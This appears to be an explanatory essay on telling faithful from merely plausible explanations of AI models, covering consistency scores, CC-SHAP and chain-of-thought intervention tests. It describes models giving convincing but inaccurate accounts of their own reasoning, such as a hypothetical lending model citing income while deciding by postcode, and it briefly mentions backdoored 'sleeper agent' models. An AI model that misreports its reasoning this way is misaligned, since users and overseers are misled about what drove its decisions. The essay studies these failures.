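# Faithful and plausible explanations of AI models, and how synthetic tests with known answers tell them apart

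## What it means for an explanation to be faithful or plausible

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a model produced a particular output. A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process has set, and a loan officer who looked at those numbers would not learn why the model turned an applicant down. Researchers have therefore built methods that give reasons people can read. Such a reason can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model, so researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the explained model (the model whose output the explanation is about) reached that output.

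Much of the research deals with three forms of explanation, which Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, illustrate with film reviews and schoolroom sums much like these:

- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. If a model classes "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative, the attribution might be 0.8 for "boring" and 0.1 for "visually ok".
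- A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer, which it typically writes after the answer: "I classed this review as negative because it calls the film boring."
- A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer: "John has 5 apples and gives away 2. 5 − 2 = 3, so the answer is 3."

A language model generates each word from the text that precedes it, so only an explanation written before the answer, such as a chain of thought, can influence that answer. Even so, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found no clear advantage for chains of thought over explanations written afterwards in describing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

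### Two definitions and a lending model

The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) about language-processing software. They define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", though they admit that nobody has a formal definition of a model's "reasoning process". They argue for asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong.

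To illustrate these definitions, suppose a hypothetical lending model receives two facts about each applicant, income and postcode, each of which is either favourable or unfavourable. The two match in 950 of 1,000 applications and differ in the other 50. The model decides by postcode alone, approving every applicant whose postcode is favourable, but it always prints "income" as its explanation.

A loan officer would find that explanation entirely reasonable. Banks are supposed to lend by income, and in 950 cases the decision is the one that an income rule would have produced. It is nevertheless unfaithful, since changing an applicant's income would change nothing. All four combinations of the two qualities are possible:

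| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A different model decides by income and prints "income" | The lending model decides by postcode and prints "income" |
| **Implausible** | The lending model decides by postcode and prints "postcode" | The lending model decides by postcode and prints "day of the week" |

Both cells of the top row contain the same word, "income", so the difference between them lies in the model, not the explanation. Asking for the explanation repeatedly doesn't help tell them apart either, because the lending model prints "income" every time. It would do well on a consistency score, which measures how well explanations or answers agree with one another.

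Whether the decision was right is a separate matter. Suppose the model rejects someone who would have repaid, and prints "postcode". The decision is bad, but the explanation is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models can also give a wrong answer along with an accurate account of what produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers to test faithfulness, because doing so brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

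An explanation can mislead readers about the model even when what it says about the world is true. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer "yes" if asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

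### What people measure when they rate explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. People asked to judge an explanation can only compare it with their own idea of a sensible reason, so their judgments measure plausibility.

Testing whether explanations help people at a task does not establish whether those explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

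Researchers often use stored human judgements instead of live raters, but comparing explanations with these judgements still measures plausibility. The best-known collection for hate speech is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers labelled about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. *HateXplain* measures plausibility by the overlap between these highlights and a model's feature attributions. It measures faithfulness with other scores, including comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the words that the attribution ranks highest are deleted. The attributions that best matched the human highlights came from a small network trained on those highlights, but its comprehensiveness was 0.281, the second lowest of the ten combinations tested. The highest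 was 0.500. Deletion scores have weaknesses, but this mismatch is what one would expect if plausibility and faithfulness are different qualities.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues against judging explanation methods by plausibility in general ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). It cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used this criterion. It argues that human reasons are a fair standard for a model's answers but a poor one for its explanations. An explanation method should show what the model relies on, as a microscope shows what is on the slide. If a model identifies bees by the flowers around them, a good method should highlight the flowers, and a method that highlights the wings instead hides the fault. Choosing the more plausible of two methods leaves the model unchanged, so it can only make the model's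 decisions look better, including the wrong ones.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also proves that if plausible explanations lead people to accept a model's suggestions, and plausibility is unrelated to whether a suggestion is right, then a person working with the model cannot outperform the better of the two working alone. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and the person accepts 60% of the model's suggestions regardless of quality. Together they are right in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 76% of cases. More persuasive explanations can raise that figure to at most 80%. The result assumes that plausibility and correctness are unrelated, so the paper keeps a role for plausibility as an intermediate measure, for instance where it helps users spot a model's errors.

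*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, asked people to rate faithfulness directly. Eight participants judged 100 hate-speech classifications under four conditions. One condition showed only the label from BERT, an older language model used as the classifier. The others added an explanation by a GPT model, which worked alone, with BERT's label, or with that label and scores from SHAP, a feature attribution method. Participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales, giving 9,600 ratings in total. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness (all r below 0.03). Trust ratings for wrong classifications were 96 to 98% of those for correct ones.

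This evidence is weaker than it looks. Eight people are too few to represent readers in general, however many ratings each of them gives. The bigger problem is that Aziz took the HateXplain highlights as the ground truth for what the output depended on. Those highlights record why crowd workers chose their labels, and BERT may have relied on other words. The workers did not agree closely either. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives their agreement on highlights as 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. So the thesis shows that one small group's ratings of "faithfulness" did not track another group's highlights, but it leaves open whether the ratings would have tracked what BERT's output actually depended on.

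Chen and colleagues avoid that difficulty by checking explanations against the model's behaviour. Readers used an explanation to infer how the model would answer related questions, and the researchers then put those questions to the model. How much an explanation helps with such predictions is called simulatability. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the readers' inferences were right about 80% of the time. Other people rated the same explanations for plausibility, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.012 with this success rate. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise in the ratings cannot account for the near-zero figure. The study covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken, and predicting outputs is only part of what faithfulness means.

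The most direct test of whether readers can tell what a model's reasoning depended on is *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025). The researchers took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again with everything else fixed. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people then answered 50 questions asking which of four sentences a later sentence had depended on. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

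Some of that failure may come from the question. In one example the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", a sentence with no mathematical content whose removal happened to change the direction of the text. A reader looking for logical support would never choose it. Scores also differed between models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. Still, Levy and colleagues established the right answers by experimenting on the model, without relying on human opinions about good reasons, so their result is much stronger evidence than the thesis.

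### When persuasion does harm and when it is the point

An unfaithful explanation is harder to catch when it is plausible, because it gives people no reason to question it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a physician using a model that predicts epilepsy. The explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, but the prediction depends on the weekday of the appointment. In the lending case, a rejected applicant who reads "income" may spend a year raising it and then be rejected again. An auditor checking for discrimination by neighbourhood may read the same word and stop looking. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading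 explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues say language models are especially prone to the problem because they learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their responses. Both stages reward text that sounds right to people. It is less clear how often the resulting explanations seriously mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations do help predict behaviour on average. It classes an explanation as highly misleading when the explanation leads every predictor model in a set to the wrong prediction. That happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models and about 15% for two small ones.

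There is evidence that explanations lead people to accept wrong answers, but it is easy to overstate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to hard science and maths problems that they mostly could not solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of answers shown alone and 66.0% of those shown with an explanation arguing that the answer was correct. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", but their results don't fully support that description. Their accuracy figures imply that acceptance rose from about 53% to 58% for wrong answers and from 61% to 75% for right ones. With 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, the five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong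 was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% when the explanation was added.

The lowest share, 40.9%, came from explanations that argued both for and against the answer. Comparison seems to help in other settings too. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted model responses regardless of the type of explanation, but when they ranked several responses side by side, they trusted those with false explanations less.

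For some purposes, a plausible explanation is what the reader needs. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!. A faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which teaches the student nothing. The explanation 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is useful whatever happened inside the model, and the student can check it. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a printout of a model's parameters is a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody can use.

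Herrewijnen and colleagues build a broader case on this, suggesting that people treat a model's self-explanations as arguments to weigh. A medical system might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can test those arguments against the patient's results without knowing how the model produced them. But when the question is about the model instead of the patient, as it is for the rejected applicant and the auditor, the reader has nothing to test the explanation against, and Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. For such cases, they propose starting from a faithful but technical explanation and having a language model put it into plain words, with a check that the meaning is preserved. The bank's letter would then be readable and still give postcode as the reason.

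## What consistency scores measure

Researchers use the word "consistency" both for agreement among explanations and for agreement between a model's answer and its own explanation. Scores of the first kind may compare explanations from repeated runs, from reworded questions, or from different explanation methods or models. The lending model's explanations are perfectly consistent with each other, because it always prints "income". They are inconsistent with its decisions, because a change of postcode can change the decision but never the explanation.

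### Repeated runs

The simplest score comes from asking the same question several times and averaging the similarity of every pair of explanations. With n runs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula is:

mean pairwise similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(eₐ, e_b), summed over all pairs of runs a < b

Here eₐ is the explanation from run a, and sim is a measure of how alike two texts are. Suppose three runs on one loan application give "income too low", "earnings insufficient" and "unfavourable postcode", and the three pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The score is 1.6 / 3, or about 0.53.

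Researchers usually compute the similarities by having a separate model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and taking the cosine of the angle between two lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The choice of measure can change whether models look more or less consistent than people. *EVADE* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested wrote explanations that shared less vocabulary with one another than human explanations did, but were closer in grammar and meaning. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) got very similar results from two measures, but both rely on embeddings.

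An average consistency score also may not show where the variation comes from. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put 44 questions about one research paper to DeepSeek eight times and found a mean similarity of 0.664 across the 28 pairs of runs. Similarity varied little between pairs, from 0.631 to 0.700, but much more between types of question. Answers about what data the paper used averaged 0.750, while answers that called for an assessment were less consistent. Explanations answer "why" questions, so a low score for them may be due as much to the question as to the model.

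The formula is the same for feature attributions, but it uses a correlation instead of a comparison of texts. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies it to LIME, a method that randomly hides parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Each run draws a new random sample, so the numbers differ slightly. The score is the average rank correlation between runs, which is high when LIME ranks the image regions in the same order each time. The explained model doesn't change between runs, so all the inconsistency comes from LIME. Repeated self-explanations are harder to interpret because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, a language model can also change its answer between runs.

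### Reworded questions, other methods and other models

Researchers also vary the wording of the question. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers about H5N1 bird flu, collected 30 responses to each prompt and averaged the similarity of all 435 pairs. To measure the effect of rewording, it used five variants of the prompt, averaged the 30 embeddings for each variant, and compared the ten pairs of averages. The two scores are not directly comparable, because averaging 30 responses cancels much of the variation between runs. The score for rewording therefore tends to be higher, even if rewording makes a difference.

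Feature attributions can be scored in a similar way. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes a test that replaces words without changing the model's decision, then correlates the importance scores from before and after. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) instead compared the five most important words before and after a change, dividing the number of words the two lists shared by the number of distinct words across both. Lists that share four words score 4/6, or 0.67. The average score was 0.894 for Llama 70B and 0.616 for the older BERT.

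Such figures depend on the explanation method as well as the model. On 180 film-review sentences, BERT's overlap was 0.549 when the researchers measured importance by leaving out one word at a time and 0.513 when they used LIME. They take the similar results as evidence that the instability comes from BERT, but this is weak evidence because both methods work by disturbing the input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) is more cautious about its own score, the average cosine between SHAP attributions for pairs of similar inputs, and warns that it "inherits explainer noise".

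The same calculation can compare two explanation methods on one input, such as the rankings from LIME and SHAP, or one method on two models. Palikhe and colleagues describe a version that compares explanations for a model and a smaller model trained to imitate it. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses models that differ only in the random choices made during training. It correlates each model's attribution with the average of the other models' attributions, then averages those correlations.

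Different models can also give similar self-explanations. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models for their three main reasons in two tasks. The average overlap between two models' reasons was 0.729 when they monitored prompts and 0.676 when they recommended advisors. In the advisor task, the overlap between different settings of GPT-5.4 was higher, at 0.827. The paper reports these figures separately from its tests of whether the reasons match what the models do.

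### A model's answer against its own explanation

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, show how to check a model's answer against its explanation. A model reads a CV and answers "no" when asked whether the candidate suits a senior software job. The researchers ask it to make a small edit that would change its answer, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then give the edited CV to the model in a new chat, where it cannot see the earlier request. If it answers "yes", the explanation passes. Results varied by model and type of explanation. On film reviews, such edits did best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blacked-out words for Falcon 40B.

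Madsen and colleagues call consistency tests a measure of faithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that such tests measure only self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining the computation that produced them. The paper treats self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and applies this argument to five families of tests.

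**Counterfactual edits.** *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that inserts words into the input until the model's answer changes. The new explanation fails if it mentions none of the inserted words. The lending model would fail a similar test if someone changed a postcode. In one example from the paper, a model judged whether a description of a musician in a black suit supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit", and answered "neutral". When "suit" was changed to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person", without mentioning "blue". The paper reports failures like this for up to 37% of examples in e-SNLI, a set of such sentence pairs, and up to 59% in CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions.

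The test can mislead because an inserted word may act indirectly. If "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall", an explanation about height would be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this and guess that it is rare, but did not check. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different objection, that random insertions produce text unlike anything in natural data.

**Inputs rebuilt from the explanation.** Atanasova and colleagues also build a new input from the explanation and count a changed answer as a failure. One model answered "neutral" and explained: "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it the new pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat." It answered that the second sentence followed from the first, which contradicts its explanation.

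This test assumes that a good explanation contains everything needed to reach the answer, but many good explanations don't. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained one model to answer common-sense questions from human explanations alone and another to answer from both the explanation and the question. The first scored 68.6% and the second 80.8%. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves out the question. The failure rates are also hard to compare across datasets. Atanasova and colleagues report failures for at most 9.7% of e-SNLI examples and 40.3% of examples from ComVE, where the task is to spot which of two sentences defies common sense. But they could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs, and the failure rate among the ones they rebuilt was as high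 as 24%.

**Robustness to noise.** Wiegreffe and colleagues add gradually increasing random numbers to the embeddings of the input words. If only the answer or only the explanation breaks down, they conclude that the model does not produce the two in closely linked ways, and it fails the test. Their model, a version of T5, passed. On the hamburger question, the answer and explanation both survived a noise level of 15 and both collapsed at 20, where the explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Parcalabescu and Frank object that nobody defined how closely the two breakdowns must match. A simpler problem is that enough noise will ruin everything a network produces, so the answer and explanation could fail together even if they have little to do with each other.

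In a companion test, Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the words that mattered most to the answer, retrained the model, and checked whether this degraded its explanations more than hiding random words did. They also hid the words that mattered most to the explanation and checked the effect on its answers. T5 passed this test too.

**Biasing features.** Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as "Suggested answer is A", or show worked examples in which the answer is always A. The chain of thought fails if the hint changes the answer and the text does not mention it. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the hint, and so should not be expected to mention it. Even then, the explanation is not accurate, because it leaves out something that changed the answer. A more serious problem is that a model that ignores every hint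 gets a perfect score, even though the test has revealed nothing about its explanations.

**Corrupted chains of thought.** Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, intervene on the reasoning text itself. Parcalabescu and Frank turn their four interventions into pass-or-fail tests:

- Cut the chain short. The model fails if its answer stays the same.
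- Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there. It fails if its answer stays the same.
- Replace the chain with dots. It fails if its answer stays the same.
- Reword the chain. It fails if its answer changes, because the answer may then depend on something in the phrasing that readers cannot see.

In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, a model correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose a different option, so the reasoning affected the answer. How often the reasoning changes the answer depends heavily on the task. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

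An unchanged answer is weak evidence of an unfaithful explanation. A model that can do a sum without writing it down may ignore a mistake inserted into the text, even if the original text described the sum correctly. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. The tests also measure different things, since a chain of thought might omit a hint and still influence the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore took chains that had failed the biasing-features test and replaced them with dots as a second test.

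Lanham and colleagues also used a measure that takes less computation, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that a weak model can look unfaithful on this measure just because it nearly always picks option A. To correct for this, they shuffled the options and divided the measure by the share of questions on which the model kept the same letter. Suppose two models both score 80% on the original measure. If one keeps its letter on 80% of questions after shuffling and the other on 25%, their corrected scores are 1.0 and 3.2, where higher means less faithful.

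The corrected score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), which led Bentham and colleagues to doubt that it measures faithfulness at all. Part of this correlation comes from the formula. With four options, a model that is always right gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, and picks the same letter about a quarter of the time when the options are shuffled, so it scores about 4. A model that guesses at random scores about 1. The accurate model therefore looks less faithful regardless of its explanations.

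### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation, without editing the input. The contributions are Shapley values, which divide a result fairly among the things that jointly produced it.

Suppose an input has two tokens (words or pieces of words), A and B. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.2 with neither token, 0.6 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the probability by 0.4 if B is absent (from 0.2 to 0.6) and by 0.6 if B is present (from 0.3 to 0.9). A's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.5. For B, the increases are 0.1 and 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.7, the total rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

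With N tokens, the Shapley value φⱼ of token j is the same average over every order in which the tokens could arrive:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S of tokens that leave out j

Here v(S) is the probability when the model is given only the tokens in S, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of 41. Even so, CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example.

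The remaining steps turn these values into a score:

1. Divide each token's value by the total size of all the values, ignoring signs. A gets 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 and B gets 0.29.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results. If A and B get 0.1 and 0.9 for the first token of a two-token explanation, and 0.3 and 0.7 for the second, the averages are 0.2 and 0.8.
3. Take the cosine between the two pairs, (0.71, 0.29) for the answer and (0.2, 0.8) for the explanation. The result is about 0.59.

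A score of 1 means that the input tokens contributed to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions. The score can fall as low as −1 because tokens that make an output less likely have negative values. CC-SHAP does not evaluate what the explanation says, so the score would be high if a postcode determined both a loan decision and the words "because of your income".

### How far the tests disagreed

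Researchers had previously tried each test on different models and data. Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests and CC-SHAP on the same 11 open models: two sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version, plus GPT-2. They used five tasks with 100 examples each. They did not include the noise tests, and they ran the test that rebuilds inputs only on ComVE. The table gives some of the results for e-SNLI. Percentages are the share of explanations that passed.

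| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Mistral 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65% | 52% | 60% | 12% | 58% |
| Biasing features | 1% | 38% | 47% | 1% | 100% |
| Chain cut short | 53% | 27% | 32% | 1% | 0% |
| Chain replaced with dots | 57% | 27% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistake inserted | 58% | 18% | 26% | 5% | 0% |
| Chain reworded | 47% | 71% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
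| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

With 100 examples, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but many of these gaps are far larger. Llama 2 7B passed between 1% and 65% of the time, depending on the test. Its chat version did better on the biasing features and rewording tests and worse on the other four, so whether chat training seems to have made the model more consistent depends on the test.

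Some of the disagreement comes from how tests count an unchanged answer. GPT-2 is so weak that it hardly ever changes its answer when researchers alter the prompt or the chain of thought. It therefore scores 0% where an unchanged answer counts as a failure and 100% where it counts as a pass, regardless of the quality of its explanations.

CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits. Their correlation was at least 0.1 in 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, while chance alone would produce about nine with samples this small. There is probably a real link, but the strongest correlation was only 0.42. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that chat models were generally more self-consistent than base models, with Falcon as an exception, and that model size made no clear difference. When they repeated the tests three times on ComVE with seven models, the results of the existing tests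 varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP scores barely changed, which makes the measure more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the comparison's results on model behavior are now mainly of historical interest. Its finding about the tests has held up better. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored self-explanations from four models with two newer faithfulness measures, one of them from Madsen and colleagues. They found that such measures can disagree substantially, and that the choice of measure affected which explanations were selected as examples for later prompts and how much those examples helped.

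Researchers still use the older tests and report the results as faithfulness. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested whether storing a model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run, harms its self-explanations. They applied CC-SHAP and biasing features to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and reported that faithfulness fell by up to 3.9%. If Parcalabescu and Frank are right, the tests measured a fall in self-consistency instead.

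## Why a high consistency score does not establish faithfulness

The lending model's perfectly consistent but false explanations already show that consistency does not guarantee faithfulness. A more general argument explains why better consistency scores would not solve the problem:

1. A consistency score depends only on outputs that someone has observed, namely a model's answers and explanations for a particular set of inputs.
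2. Two models can produce the same outputs for those inputs while working differently.
3. If an explanation describes the point on which the two models differ, it is faithful to at most one of them.

The two models get the same score, so we cannot tell from the score which of them the explanation describes correctly. The argument also applies to CC-SHAP, because it computes Shapley values from the model's probabilities, which are also outputs.

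A second lending model could decide by income and also print "income". In the 950 applications where income and postcode match, it would approve and reject the same people as the first model and print the same word. Any score an evaluator computes from these cases would therefore be the same for both models, but the explanation would be true only of the second.

The models make opposite decisions in the other 50 cases, but an evaluator may never come across them. A random sample of 20 applications has about a 35% chance of containing none of them. Even including them would not change a score that only compares explanations with one another.

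A high score can be weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 explanations are faithful, and that 95% of the faithful ones and 80% of the unfaithful ones score high. Then 475 of the 875 high-scoring explanations are faithful, or 54%, compared with 50% of all the explanations. A high score would be strong evidence if unfaithful explanations usually scored low, but nobody can check that without knowing which explanations are unfaithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must instead rely on substitutes that make different assumptions.

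### Models that agree on every input

The second premise is easy to accept when the evaluator has only a few inputs, but new inputs may make the models' outputs differ. The two lending models, for example, disagree about an applicant with a good income and a bad postcode. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that such inputs can expose an unfaithful explanation, but they regard any passed test as provisional, because researchers may not yet have found the edit that reveals the inconsistency. They point to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers took some time to notice that a bias in the data often let these models answer correctly from the second sentence alone.

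A harder case is two models that agree on every possible input but compute their outputs differently. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6, but the intermediate value differs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the weights of a two-layer linear network can change continuously in this way, changing the internal computation but not the output.

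*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a more elaborate pair of networks. In one, four noisy units feed signals back to one another, while in the other the signals travel along a chain. After a fixed delay, both outputs depend on the input in exactly the same way, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials are run. Recording an internal unit one step earlier reveals a difference. The paper proves that every network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that matches it at any chosen delay.

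Whether an explanation can be faithful to one such twin and not the other depends on whether faithfulness concerns behaviour or mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this assumption is right, the second premise fails for models that agree on every input, and a method that explained them differently would be unfaithful by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption but do not defend it. The pairs above are counterexamples to it if "reasoning" means what happens inside the network.

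*RFEval* (2026) takes a behavioural approach, testing faithfulness using only the text that the model writes, because a complete account of the model's internal numbers would be incomprehensible. It still requires more than consistency. The reasoning must keep to one coherent position, and changing the reasoning must affect what follows it.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) similarly distinguishes two definitions. The weaker one requires a model's written reasoning step and answer to be consistent with the problem. The stronger one requires the answer to follow the change when the step is altered, as in the tests by Lanham and colleagues. A model that meets the stronger definition also meets the weaker one, but the reverse does not hold, because a correct step may not affect the answer.

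Much of the disagreement disappears once the explanation is specific. Two lending models might both decide by postcode. The first looks the postcode up in a list of approved areas. The second estimates local house prices and approves anyone above a threshold, which happens to give the same decision as the list for every postcode. "Because of your postcode" is faithful to both models, but "because your postcode is not on our list" is faithful only to the first. A rejected applicant can manage without the more specific explanation, but a bank about to update its house prices needs it, because the update will change the second model's decisions and not the first's.

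A high consistency score does not establish faithfulness on either view. Even someone who cares only about behaviour needs the explanation to hold for all relevant inputs, and the score covers only the tested ones.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that judging a self-explanation requires looking inside the model. But looking inside does not guarantee a correct account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

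The paper reports a similar result for BERT. For each layer, it averaged the numbers that the network computes for each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those averages whether a review was positive. It did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained network, which would normally suggest that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. But their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer.

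The likely reason is that positive and negative reviews use different words, and random layers scramble that information without destroying it. A probe can therefore succeed by using information from the input, regardless of what the network has learned. Repeating the analysis on new reviews would probably give similar results for the same reason, so a high consistency score would not show that the results reflect what the network has learned.

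Some findings remain when a trained network is compared with random ones. In BERT's middle layers, probes for parts of speech still do better on the trained network than on the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes for the location of places do better on the trained model than on a randomised version by the final layers. The paper also cites 2018 work showing that heat maps of the important parts of an image can look sensible even after the network's weights are randomised.

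An explanation of a random network can still be faithful if it correctly describes how the network computes its output. But finding a concept in a network with a probe does not show that the network has learned or uses that concept.

### Whether consistency is even necessary

Parcalabescu and Frank have good reason to say that self-consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness. A model may produce its answer and its explanation through separate processes whose outputs happen to agree, and they mention "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears.

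Their claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness is doubtful for models that reason differently from run to run. Suppose a third lending model decides by income in 60% of runs and by postcode in the other 40%, and always prints the factor it used. Every explanation is faithful, but two runs on the same application give the same explanation only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the bank made the model print "income" every time without changing how it decides, agreement would rise to 100% and 40% of the explanations would be false.

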